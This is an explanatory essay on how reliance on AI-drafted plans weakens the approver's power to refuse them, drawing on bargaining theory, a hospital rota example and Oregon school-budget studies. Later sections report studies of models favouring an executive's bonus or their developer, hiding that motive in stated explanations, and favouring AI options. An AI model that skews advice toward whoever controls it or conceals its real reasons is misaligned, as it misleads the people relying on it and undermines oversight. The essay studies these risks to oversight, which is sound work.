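# How dependence on AI-drafted plans raises the cost of refusing them

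## What happens when a person refuses a plan that an AI drafted?

An AI system that drafts plans usually submits each one to a person with the authority to approve or refuse it. Hospitals use software this way to write staff rotas, and technology companies use it to change their own programs. The person's approval is the safeguard, because nothing takes effect without it.

A ward manager who rejects an AI-drafted rota still needs a rota. She may make one by an older method, wait for another draft, or run the ward without one. If all of these options are bad enough, she will approve a rota she dislikes. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades in votes, wage talks and supply contracts, under the name of bargaining theory. An organisation that relies on an AI planner may be in a worse position each time it wants to refuse a plan, and its staff might eventually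 stop refusing plans even though they still have the right to.

### A hospital rota

Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust has to staff its Liverpool hospital around the clock. According to the Hartree Centre's *Modernising NHS staffing schedules with advanced rota optimisation*, senior clinicians there had to spend days each month managing rotas on spreadsheets, and the work often led to conflicts between colleagues. The Hartree Centre, a British public centre for high-performance computing, built the hospital an optimisation model that searches possible on-call rotas for one that meets requirements such as annual leave, eligibility, preferred working days and individual contracts. Coordinators generate a rota through a simple interface and keep control of the result. *Patchwork Health launches AI-powered preference-based rostering tool for NHS clinicians* (Hornbeck, 2026) reported that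 NHS trusts in England were already adopting a similar commercial product, though this comes from the vendor's own announcement.

The proposer is the party that drafts the plan, here the software together with the people who build and run it. The approver, here the coordinator, can accept or refuse the plan but does not write it. (A coordinator who can easily edit the draft by hand is partly a proposer, so less of what follows applies to her.) The fall-back, which the academic literature also calls the reversion, is whatever happens if she refuses. Suppose that at this hospital the clinicians would go back to the spreadsheet.

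The preference gap is the distance between the plan the proposer would choose and the plan the approver would choose. An optimisation program can create this gap even though it has no wishes, because it ranks rotas by a measure that people chose. If they defined a fair rota as one that gives everybody the same number of weekend shifts, the program will reject a rota that gives fewer to a surgeon with a newborn, which the coordinator might think fairer. The gap is harder to locate with a large language model, the kind of AI system that writes text and code, because its tendencies come from training and nobody wrote them down as a formula. When the gap is zero, a weak position does the approver no harm, because she would choose the same plan as the proposer.

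### The floor under the outcome

Suppose the coordinator could score every outcome from 0 to 100, counting both the quality of the rota and the labour that went into it. The rota she would choose if she had unlimited time scores 100. The software's draft scores 70. If she refuses the draft, senior clinicians spend two days on the spreadsheet and produce a decent rota, but the loss of their time lowers the score to 55. She therefore approves the draft, though she would have refused one that scored 50.

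The right to refuse sets a minimum on the value a person gets from the outcome. Let v(x) be the value she places on a plan x, and v(r) the value she places on the fall-back r. She approves x when v(x) ≥ v(r) and refuses otherwise, so she always gets at least v(r). This assumes that she can judge a draft correctly when she sees it. The right also protects only her, because the surgeons on the rota have no veto, and their own minimum may be lower.

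A person will accept any draft that is at least as good as what she gets by refusing. Suppose a coordinator's fall-back is a spreadsheet, but the clinician who maintained it leaves and nobody else understands it, so refusal now leads to an outcome worth 20. The coordinator has the same authority to refuse as before, but she will now approve a draft that scores 25. The setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, describes how far a proposer can exploit a poor fall-back when the proposal is take-it-or-leave-it.

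The cost of refusing a plan is v(x) − v(r), the value of the draft minus the value of the fall-back. With a draft worth 70, it was 15 points while the spreadsheet worked and 50 points afterwards. The cost can also rise because the drafts get better. If the software improves until its rota scores 95 and the spreadsheet still gives 55, refusing costs 40 points, but the coordinator is better off than before and the floor has not moved, because only a decline in the fall-back lowers it. An organisation that comes to rely on a good planner will probably see its drafts improve and its spreadsheet decay at the same time, and it cannot tell from the cost of refusal alone how much of the change came from each.

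### Refusing one plan and refusing the planner

When the coordinator rejects a particular rota, she would normally change a setting and run the program again rather than use the spreadsheet. Refusing one plan therefore often gets her another from the same planner minutes later, with almost no effort. But she cannot use this method to get a rota that the program ranks low by its own measure. If she objects to how the program measures fairness, each new draft will have the same defect in a different arrangement.

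Refusing the planner means no longer using the system that makes the proposals. The hospital must then either return entirely to the older method, which takes days of senior clinicians' time every month, or buy a different system. A coordinator can reject a rota, but the decision to drop the software would usually belong to the hospital's management.

Faster software can make it easier to reject a draft, even as each year without the spreadsheet makes it harder to give up the software. An office could reject drafts every day and still have no practical way to leave. The supplier would then have less reason to fix a defect that runs through all the drafts, because it would be less likely to lose the customer.

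*How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border Business, 2026) summarises a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of the small businesses that use AI said that limiting access to it would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their bottom line. The Chamber lobbies on AI rules and has an interest in such answers. Most of the owners had presumably never experienced such limits, so their predictions are weak evidence of how much they would actually lose.

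### How the fall-back gets worse

A fall-back can decline in three ways, and the rota shows all of them.

The alternatives to an AI-drafted plan disappear as people stop using them. The Alder Hey software replaces manual spreadsheets, as intended. Spreadsheets that nobody updates go out of date, and clinicians who know how to balance a rota retire without their successors learning how. The Hartree Centre describes the current system, which covers on-call planning, as one phase, with full rota management as the aim of future work. Each extension would leave fewer staff who still do any scheduling by hand. A supplier that knows a customer has no alternative can also ask for better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

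Refusing a plan has worse consequences when there is less time to replace it. If the coordinator rejects a rota three weeks before it begins, the clinicians can take two days to make another, but if she rejects it the evening before, the hospital starts the month with last month's rota or with none. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the draft arrives late or sits unread.

Once a draft circulates, other people start to act as if it will be approved. Surgeons book holidays around it, schedulers fill the operating lists, and parents get dates for their children's operations. The plan still has no formal standing, because the coordinator who has to approve it has signed nothing. But refusing it now would cancel arrangements that other people made in good faith, and she will see that as a reason not to refuse, even if she would have rejected the same draft on the first morning.

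These declines differ in how long they last. The time available to replace a draft resets with each month's rota, so a hospital that gets its drafts too late can fix this by asking for them earlier. Lost skill carries over from one month to the next, and regaining it takes training and practice. The effects on other people's arrangements vary. A cancelled holiday is over in a month, but a neighbouring department that has reorganised its own staffing around the software will resist a change for much longer. The declines also make each other worse. If only one person can still operate the spreadsheet, it is a tolerable fall-back with three weeks' notice but useless overnight.

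### How much AI systems already draft

The broadest measure of AI use by U.S. firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. It has since risen to 24.6% of all employer businesses for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the Bureau's results. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same data that the share among firms with 250 or more employees averaged about 41% over the six surveys to that date. These figures can't be compared with those from earlier years because, until November 2025, the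 Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

Using AI in some function is very different from having it draft plans. A supplement to the same survey, covering the winter of 2025–26, comes closer to measuring the latter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of the firms that used AI used it for strategy and business development, and that writing or editing was the most common task for workers with generative AI, at 85%. Since about 18% of all firms used AI then, roughly one firm in twelve was using it for strategy. Most adopters (57%) used it in three functions or fewer. Only about 10% of the businesses in the sample responded, and "using AI for strategy" may mean anything from a market summary to a full draft plan.

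Small firms' use of AI for planning seems to be growing fast. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026 in which 42% of AI-using businesses used it for financial analysis and business planning, up from 18% in 2024. All 2,473 respondents were alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, and 86% of them used AI, several times the Census share. They are clearly not typical of small firms, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

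The highest figures come from inside the AI industry. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The company counted lines of code, which measure quantity and not importance. For research it has a broader index, which rates tasks by how much of the work the AI system does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gave the result: in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. To lead, on this scale, is to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated no area of its work as fully autonomous. It also did the rating itself, from internal records such as Slack messages, according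 to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal figures and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These findings support the general direction of the company's account but don't confirm the 26%.

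People still set most of the direction, at least when they work with the AI turn by turn. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. An AI classifier sorted the decisions, and the sample excluded non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of the total. Taken at face value, the finding means that programmers today mostly approve the execution of plans that are still largely their own, and that it remains the exception for the AI to plan and the person only to say yes or no. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions for each instruction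 from the user, compared with about eight where the user kept control of execution, so more finished work rests on the plan by the time the user next has a chance to object.

Counts of refusals are scarcer than counts of drafts, and harder to interpret. Anthropic's automated monitor, which checks its agents' actions before they run, blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions it handled in August 2026, as Raj reported. The rate could be that low because the agents rarely attempt anything objectionable or because the monitor misses a good deal. Approvals by people are ambiguous for another reason. A hospital coordinator who signs every monthly rota for a year may like the rotas, or she may never have had a tolerable alternative, and her record of signatures would be the same either way. To distinguish the two, we would need to know what the hospital would have done in a month when she refused.

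## Why does a worse fall-back let the proposer ask for more?

A proposer who knows how bad the approver's fall-back is can draft a plan that is only slightly better. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much the proposer gains from this. They considered American local referendums, in which a school board or public agency puts a budget to voters who can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. Economists had usually assumed that such votes produce the budget the median voter wants, where as many voters want more than she does as want less. That result depends on competition, because a rival can beat an excessive proposal by offering a smaller one. A school board has no rival, so if voters reject its budget, they get whatever the law prescribes, such as last year's budget or nothing.

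Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the board wants the largest budget that will pass. A board can want this without being greedy, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that schools matter more than the voters think. They also assumed a single vote in which everybody takes part, and a board that knows what the voters want. The law sets the fall-back, so the board can't choose it.

### Eight minus the fall-back

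Suppose the hospital coordinator judges a rota only by how many doctors it puts on call each night. She thinks four is right and likes a rota less the further it is from four in either direction, so her preferences are single-peaked. To make the arithmetic easier, assume also that one doctor too many is as bad to her as one too few. Finally, suppose the software's measure gives so much weight to cover that a rota always scores higher with more doctors on call.

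Let x be the number of doctors in the draft and r the number on call if she refuses. She approves when the draft is at least as close to four as the fall-back is, or |x − 4| ≤ |r − 4|. If r is below 4, she approves anything from r up to 8 − r. In general, an approver with ideal p and fall-back q accepts everything between q and 2p − q, as Cameron and McCarty (2004) explain in their review, *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*.

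The proposer then picks the plan it ranks highest among those that will pass. If the fall-back is a spreadsheet that puts three doctors on call each night, that plan has five. If the spreadsheet goes out of date and fills only two slots, the plan has six, and if it fills only one, seven.

| Doctors on call if she refuses | Drafts she approves | Outcome if the proposer wants as many as possible | Outcome if the proposer's ideal is 7 |
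| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 7 |

When the proposer wants as many doctors as possible, the coordinator gains nothing from the draft, because five doctors are just as bad to her as three. The proposer gets the whole benefit of replacing the spreadsheet.

A proposer with an ideal plan of its own asks for no more than that ideal. If the software ranks seven doctors above every other number, it drafts seven whether the fall-back is one or zero. Once the proposer can get its ideal, a worse fall-back makes refusal more painful but doesn't change the plan. Romer and Rosenthal also considered such a proposer and found that it changed their result only trivially.

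If the fall-back is already above the coordinator's ideal, a proposer who wants more cannot get it. If the old spreadsheet put five doctors on call, she would refuse any draft with more than five, so a proposer who wanted seven could do no better than the fall-back. The proposer benefits when the fall-back errs in the opposite direction from what it wants. If a hospital's staff would overstaff the rota by hand, a planner that also favours overstaffing cannot push the number higher.

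### Why the result holds for other fall-backs and other voters

The coordinator's fall-back may also be bad for reasons unrelated to the number of doctors, such as the two days it takes senior clinicians to make a rota by hand. Romer and Rosenthal's Proposition 1 covers this case. They say that one fall-back dominates another if no voter likes it less and at least one likes it more. Under Proposition 1, the budget that passes against the dominated fall-back is at least as large as the one that passes against the better fall-back.

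Anyone who would approve a plan over a good fall-back would also approve it over a worse one. Every plan that could pass before can therefore still pass, and perhaps some others can too, so the setter can't end up with less. If the coordinator counts the two lost days as equivalent to one more missing doctor, a spreadsheet rota with three doctors is as bad to her as one with two and no lost days, and she will approve a draft with six.

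Voters may disagree about which fall-back is worse. Someone who wants a tiny school budget would rather have a fall-back of 1 than 3. Proposition 2 deals with this when the fall-back is a spending level with the same tax rules as the proposal. As long as the fall-back is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never lowers the budget that passes.

A voter who prefers a budget of 5 to a fall-back of 3 must have an ideal above 3, since her preferences have a single peak. She likes a fall-back of 1 even less, so she still votes for 5. Voters who would welcome a cut to 1 already opposed 5. The setter therefore loses no supporters when the fall-back drops, and may gain some. If the fall-back is already at or above the median voter's ideal, no majority will approve more, and the setter has to accept the fall-back.

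### The old bridge and the zero budget

Romer and Rosenthal illustrated the result with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Building the new bridge destroys the old one, and the department wants to spend as much as three voters will let it. The worse the old bridge is, the more money a majority will approve for the new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if the new bridge is worth building at all, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. When the old bridge is bad enough, all three voters would prefer a smaller budget than the one approved, but the department doesn't offer one.

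Which voter's consent the department needs also depends on the condition of the old bridge. In the example, each of the three voters is decisive at some point, and the median voter often isn't. Similarly, when a committee votes on AI-drafted plans, which member tips the decision could depend on how bad the alternative has become.

Romer and Rosenthal then applied the argument to a 1976 bill before Congress, which would have required Congress to reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years, with a review that started from zero. Supporters hoped to eliminate programmes that had outlived their purpose. Romer and Rosenthal expected the bill to lead to larger budgets for programmes that Congress wanted to keep, because an agency could make Congress choose between its proposal and no programme at all. In the rota example, lowering the fall-back from 3 to 0 raises the plan from 5 to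 8. They concluded that a fall-back above zero would control such budgets better. For the same reason, voters may be better off if an agency can collect some tax without asking them.

They suggested the point about zero budgets, which went beyond their formal model, and thought it most likely where overworked committees stopped reviewing budgets carefully. Oregon's school budgets offered a way to test the underlying theory because the law fixed their fall-backs, which varied from district to district.

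The paradox also applies to approval rules for software. A hospital that distrusts its rota program might decide that no rota takes effect without the coordinator's signature. If refusing then leaves the ward with no rota, she has the formal power to refuse but a terrible fall-back. She would be in a stronger position if last month's rota continued until she signed a new one.

### What an unbroken record of approvals means

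In this model the approver never refuses a plan, because the proposer knows exactly what she will accept and never drafts anything beyond it. Cameron and McCarty conclude that how often someone uses a veto doesn't show how much power it gives them, so a year of signed rotas is hard to interpret. The coordinator would sign every rota whether her fall-back was 3 or 1, but she would get five doctors on call with a fall-back of 3 and seven with a fall-back of 1.

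Refusing in the hope of a better offer doesn't help her either, if both sides know each other's preferences. Cameron and McCarty review a result by the political scientist David Primo, in whose model the proposer keeps making offers until the approver accepts one. The proposer makes the same offer every time, however patient either side is. The approver can't threaten to hold out, because she would accept that offer in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument fails when the proposer is unsure of her preferences, because it can then learn about them from a refusal.

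Primo's game ends with the first approval. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who keeps proposing to a group of voters, with each approved policy becoming the new fall-back. It finds that in many settings she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fall-back.

Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Its predictions depend on what both sides want, what the rules allow, how far ahead voters look, and who knows what. With an AI planner, the assumptions about what both sides want and who knows what may not hold.

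### Does it matter if an AI planner has no aims?

One objection is that a rota program only carries out a calculation. Unlike a school superintendent, who values schools and pushes for money, it doesn't want anything and so has no reason to exploit the coordinator's weakness.

The objection holds when there is no preference gap, and a small gap does little damage. A planner whose ideal is five will never draft more than five, however bad the spreadsheet gets. In this example the coordinator's loss is the smaller of the preference gap and the distance between the fall-back and what she wants. An organisation can therefore limit its loss by either keeping the planner's preferences close to the approver's or maintaining a good fall-back.

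But the result does not require the planner to scheme. Suppose the software simply drafts its top-ranked rota, with seven doctors, and takes no account of what she will accept. With a fall-back of 3, she refuses and ends up one doctor short of her ideal. A cunning proposer would have drafted five, which is one doctor over. Her loss is the same in both cases. With a fall-back of 1, both planners draft seven and she approves. The gap only has to exist in the ranking. (A planner that its developers trained on records of which drafts people approved might learn to draft close to the limit anyway.)

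A gap can come from the institution that deploys the planner. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should fund an investment, such as a research programme. Cutting the investment would raise short-term income, and the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if income reached a target. In some trials the company was about to narrowly miss the target, and in others it was about to clear it. They also varied two sentences of the instructions, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They told all the models to be objective.

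Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cuts that were 8.1 percentage points larger when his bonus was at stake, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor and 3.5 for those that reported to the board. The 3.8-point difference between the chief executive and the auditor is modest and statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). The difference was 4.2 points and statistically stronger when So and Imas compared the chief executive with the board and auditor combined. The effect disappeared for an investment that couldn't affect the bonus. In a follow-up, it was larger when the bonus went to the model's supervisor than when it went to another executive. Three of the eight models showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus. Several of the eight had newer successors by the time of the tests in April 2026.

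This kind of loyalty doesn't always hurt the approver. When a chief executive approves the plan himself, the planner favors him at the shareholders' expense. But it would hurt a ward coordinator who approves rotas from software that reports to the finance director.

The vendor may also have its own interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers often profit from keeping users engaged and also control the training, persona and memory that shape the system's responses. Users can't tell whose interest a response serves, because each one can look helpful on its own. The paper argues for a legal duty of loyalty but doesn't measure harm.

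There is some evidence that AI systems favour their developers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, report that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators, and compare this with the creators' public promises of neutrality. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a user who was thinking of investing in the company that made the model asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. A low answer would favour the investment. The researchers checked whether the model acknowledged the conflict of interest in its reasoning or its answer. They concluded that a model's own values silently shape its answers.

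Training can also produce a gap that nobody intended. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI options first. A planner with this tendency would probably propose more automation than a neutral adviser would. Staff who approved its plans would then have less manual practice to fall back on.

These studies measured answers to questions, not decisions to approve or refuse a plan. They make it likely that preference gaps exist, but they don't show how large the gaps are in rotas or software projects. For many routine plans the gap might be close to zero, in which case the fall-back hardly matters.

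### When the approver is wrong about the fall-back

So far the coordinator has known what would happen if she refused. In practice she has to estimate it, and she approves any draft that is better than her estimate.

Suppose the spreadsheet would really put three doctors on call, but she believes it would manage only one. She will approve a draft with seven, which is three more than her ideal of four, although refusing would have left her only one short. The right to refuse normally keeps her from ending up worse off than the fall-back, but it fails to do so if she thinks the fall-back is worse than it is. The proposer gains as much from her mistake as it would if the spreadsheet had really decayed that far.

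The mistake is easy to make when the proposer describes the alternative. A rota program might attach a note to each draft estimating how many shifts manual scheduling would leave empty. The supplier has a commercial reason to make the estimate high, and a coordinator who hasn't used the spreadsheet for two years has little to check it against. The stated reasons for a plan can also leave out something important. In one trial that So and Imas describe, the model's reasoning trace included a calculation that cutting research would earn the chief executive his bonus, and a remark that the bonus should not drive the decision. The explanation it delivered included neither, and gave the loss of a lead chemist and pressure on margins as reasons. They caution that this one example doesn't establish why the two texts differed.

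An approver who overrates her fall-back makes a different mistake. If she believes it is three doctors when it is one, she will refuse a draft with six and end up with one, which is worse for her. But if the proposer knows what she believes, it will propose five to get her approval, and she will do better than if she had known the truth.

The coordinator can also be suspicious of the software. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) studies voters who don't know what happens if a proposal fails, while the setter does. The voters can learn something from the proposal because what the setter asks for depends on what it knows. In *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993), the setter is also unsure what the voters want. It then proposes less than it would if the voters knew the fall-back, and its proposals pass more often, so private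 knowledge doesn't always lead a proposer to ask for more. These results describe voters who reason correctly about the setter's motives, which a busy coordinator isn't doing if she takes the software's note at face value.

A proposer can gain even from entirely true information. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models an approver who is unsure which plan would suit her best and a proposer who decides what evidence to produce. The fall-back is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. The approver will accept anything up to twice her expected ideal, as in the rota example.

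Suppose her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Her expected ideal is 0, so without evidence she refuses every plan above the fall-back. The proposer's best option is to commission a test that reveals only whether her ideal is above −1/3. There is a two-thirds chance that it is, in which case her expected ideal rises to 1/3 and she approves a plan at 2/3. The test is honest, but on average she is no better off than if she had refused, so the proposer gets all the benefit. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion helps the proposer most when the expected gap between the two sides is large.

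### When the approver can't see what is in the plan

Approvers may understand the fall-back better than the draft. A coordinator knows roughly what last month's rota was like, but a new one may contain hundreds of shifts that she only has time to skim. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, studied this situation in ballot initiatives, where voters know the current law but are unsure what the proposed one would do.

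He found that the setter then has no reason to compromise. Voters can't reward a moderate proposal if they can't tell it from an extreme one, so the setter proposes what it wants. The fall-back no longer affects the content of the plan, but it still affects whether the plan passes. Suppose the coordinator thinks a draft is equally likely to contain four, five, six or seven doctors. If she approves it, she expects to end up 1.5 doctors away from her ideal of four. With a fall-back of three she refuses, because that is only one away. With a fall-back of two she approves, because that is two away. If the software's ideal is seven, she then gets seven, which is worse for her than refusing.

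Lupia also found that voters can do well with very little information. If a proposal is expensive to make, voters can infer that it would change a good deal, and those who are happy with the current law can safely vote against it. In his laboratory elections without any cue, 67% of votes matched what the voter would have chosen with full information, and the option that was better for the median voter won 22 of 40 elections. When the setter had to pay to make a proposal, those figures rose to 73% and 69 of 80. With full information, they were 95% and 37 of 40.

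AI planners remove this cue, because another draft takes almost no effort to produce. The coordinator can't tell from the arrival of a new rota how much it differs from the old one.

Lupia also examined endorsements as a cue. In his model, an endorser who knows the plan and always tells the truth helps voters even by revealing only the direction of the change. In an exit poll on California's 1988 insurance initiatives, he found that voters who knew where the main interest groups stood, but couldn't answer questions about the details, voted much like similar voters who could. The coordinator's equivalent would be a colleague who has read the rota and can tell her whether it puts more or fewer doctors on call than last month's. A summary from the program that drafted the rota would not be a substitute, because it comes from the proposer.

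## Have proposers gained from a worse fall-back in practice?

Most of the evidence on whether proposers ask for more when refusal would hurt the approver comes from school budgets in Oregon. In the 1970s, school boards there asked for more money, and generally got it, in districts where a refusal could mean closed schools. The estimates fit the theory less well in districts where the fall-back budget was enough to keep schools open. Laboratory experiments have found that people sometimes refuse an offer they consider unfair even when refusing costs them money.

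### Votes on school budgets in 1971

Oregon's constitution limited the property tax that a school district could collect without a vote. A board that wanted more had to win a local referendum, and if it lost, the district had to manage on what the law already allowed. According to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985), some districts had closed their schools or come close to it because of this limit and the schools' heavy reliance on property tax.

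Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that held budget votes in 1971. The average board first proposed to spend $957 per pupil, including state aid. If voters refused, the average district had $258 per pupil from local sources, plus the aid. This fall-back varied by district, and the board couldn't change it during the year.

They estimated how the proposals depended on the fall-back, after allowing for family income, the cost of school spending to each household, and the number of pupils per family:

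ln(proposal) = demand + 0.134·H + 0.186·ln(Z)

H is 1 if the fall-back is too low to keep the schools open and 0 otherwise. Z is the fall-back in dollars per pupil, but any fall-back below the closure point counts as equal to it, on the assumption that the threat of closure is equally strong however large the shortfall. The researchers didn't observe the closure point directly, so they used the value that best fitted the data, which was $211 with a standard error of about $39.

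The coefficient of 0.134 means that boards just below the closure point proposed 14.3% more than similar boards just above it. The standard error is 0.047, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the setter model predicts it.

Above the closure point, the coefficient of 0.186 means that a board with a 10% better fall-back proposed about 1.8% more, whereas in the simple model it would propose less. With a fall-back of about $434, roughly twice the closure point, the estimated proposal is as large as in a district that faces closure. Earlier theoretical work by Romer and Rosenthal had suggested that the direction is ambiguous when a board can't predict who will turn out to vote. Districts that cared more about schools may also have given themselves higher tax limits, which would link good fall-backs to large budgets without one causing the other. The evidence for the model is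 therefore strongest where refusal would have meant closure, and weak where it would only have been inconvenient.

Voters also seem to have been wrong about their fall-back. The estimates imply that they overlooked about 97% of state aid when they judged a budget. Aid alone averaged $229 per pupil, more than the closure point, so voters who counted it would have placed nearly every district above that point. Boards gained from a threat that was often weaker than voters believed, as a rota program would if the coordinator underrated the spreadsheet she could fall back on. Ladha and colleagues inferred this mistake from spending patterns, not from a survey of voters.

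### What a refusal achieved

In the simple model no budget ever fails, but voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal. Boards made mistakes that lost them votes. The researchers estimate that asking for $50 per pupil too much cut the expected yes vote in an average district from 53.5% to 44.6%.

Voters gained little by refusing. After a defeat, 16 of the 42 boards put the same budget to voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. State law allowed up to six votes that year, but all 111 districts had approved a budget by the fourth.

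Ladha and colleagues suggested that supporters became more likely to vote as closure came nearer, and that some opponents changed their minds. In some districts the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially. They also cited a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, after more women with school-age children turned out. The boards therefore didn't need to improve their offers, because the prospect of closure won them enough votes. A coordinator who rejects a rota and then receives nearly the same one again is in a similar position, since the main difference the second time is that the start date is closer.

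### What changed when the fall-back improved

Districts with low fall-backs may differ from other districts in ways researchers can't measure, so a change in the law is a better test than a comparison between districts. Oregon's politicians tried several times to make school closures less likely. In 1977, voters rejected, by 252,061 to 112,570, a "safety net" that would have let a district collect the previous year's operating levy plus 6% after two failed votes. The Legislative Revenue Office thought fear of higher taxes and of losing local control explained the defeat of many such measures. That fear is consistent with the setter model, since a higher fall-back helps only voters who don't already consider the existing one too high.

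In 1979 the legislature split each request into two parts. Ballot A asked for a base amount plus an allowance for growth, which was usually enough to keep the schools open, and ballot B asked for anything above that. This should weaken a board. Suppose the hospital coordinator wants four doctors on call and would have none if she refused. She would approve a single draft with eight doctors. If the software had to request the first four and the other four separately, she would approve the first request and refuse the second.

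Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2015), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, applied this kind of reasoning to Oregon elections from 1980 to 1983, when the rules changed abruptly. They predicted that when voters decided on two budget proposals at once, the second would meet more opposition, and that a board free to choose would make only one proposal.

Overall property tax levies don't show that splitting the request between ballots A and B restrained spending. They rose by 17.5% in 1980 and 20.5% in 1981, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office. But the state paid part of homeowners' tax bills on ballot A and not on ballot B, which made ballot A cheaper to approve, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the split.

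In 1987 Oregon voters approved a different safety net, which until 1990 let a district whose voters refused a budget spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compares this period with the years before 1987, when the fall-back was often zero or very low. It finds that the safety net "sharply limited" school boards' ability to use the fall-back as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is the most direct evidence that a proposer loses power when the approver's fall-back improves, though other changes in Oregon over those years could have contributed to the result.

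Voters also used their right to refuse. By May 1989, 48 districts were living on the safety net, as Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*, reported. The contrast with 1971, when every district in the sample eventually approved a budget, suggests that refusal had become something voters could live with. (The 1971 sample covered about a third as many districts as the state had in 1989, so the comparison is rough.)

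A fall-back that voters can tolerate isn't necessarily good for the schools. Josephine County's district, with 5,600 pupils, had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier. It had laid off 65 employees, had no music, art or physical education teachers, and for a time ran no school buses. The children couldn't vote, and some voters had no children at school. Similarly, a hospital coordinator with a good spreadsheet can refuse rotas more freely, but surgeons or patients may not prefer the result.

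### Proposers who get less than the model allows

Not every school board wants the largest budget it can get. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York State school districts in 1975–76, 142 of which lost their first vote. Large districts behaved more like the budget-maximisers of the model, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. This fits the idea that a proposer who wants the same thing as the approver gains nothing from the approver's weakness. However, the study doesn't show whether a worse fall-back helps proposers, because it didn't compare good fall-backs with bad ones.

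Romer and Rosenthal worked on most of the studies that test their model. Stevens and Mason (1996) independently analysed Oregon's referendums of 1981 to 1986 in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*. They found that spending depended on the decisions of school boards and administrators as well as on the traits of the median voter. This suggests that boards had some power of their own, but it does not show that the power came from the fall-back.

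An influential economic theory of bureaucracy assumes that an agency with sole control of the agenda can get its favourite among all the plans that would beat the status quo in a vote. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested this assumption in laboratory experiments and found that sole control let a person bargain with a voting body but not impose a favourite plan on it. Altfeld and Miller (1984), in *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, varied both expertise and agenda control in the same committee setting and found that a monopoly on either gave an outsider influence over the committee.

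School budgets are also simpler than most plans an AI system would draft. Each budget is mainly one number, so voters can tell whether it is too high even if they know little else about it. A rota or a change to a computer program can be objectionable in many ways. School board members also lived among their voters and had to face them at the next meeting, which might have restrained them in a way that doesn't apply to software. The Oregon results are good evidence that a disastrous fall-back helps a proposer, but we can infer little from the 14.3% estimate about how much an AI planner would gain.

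### Refusing an unfair offer

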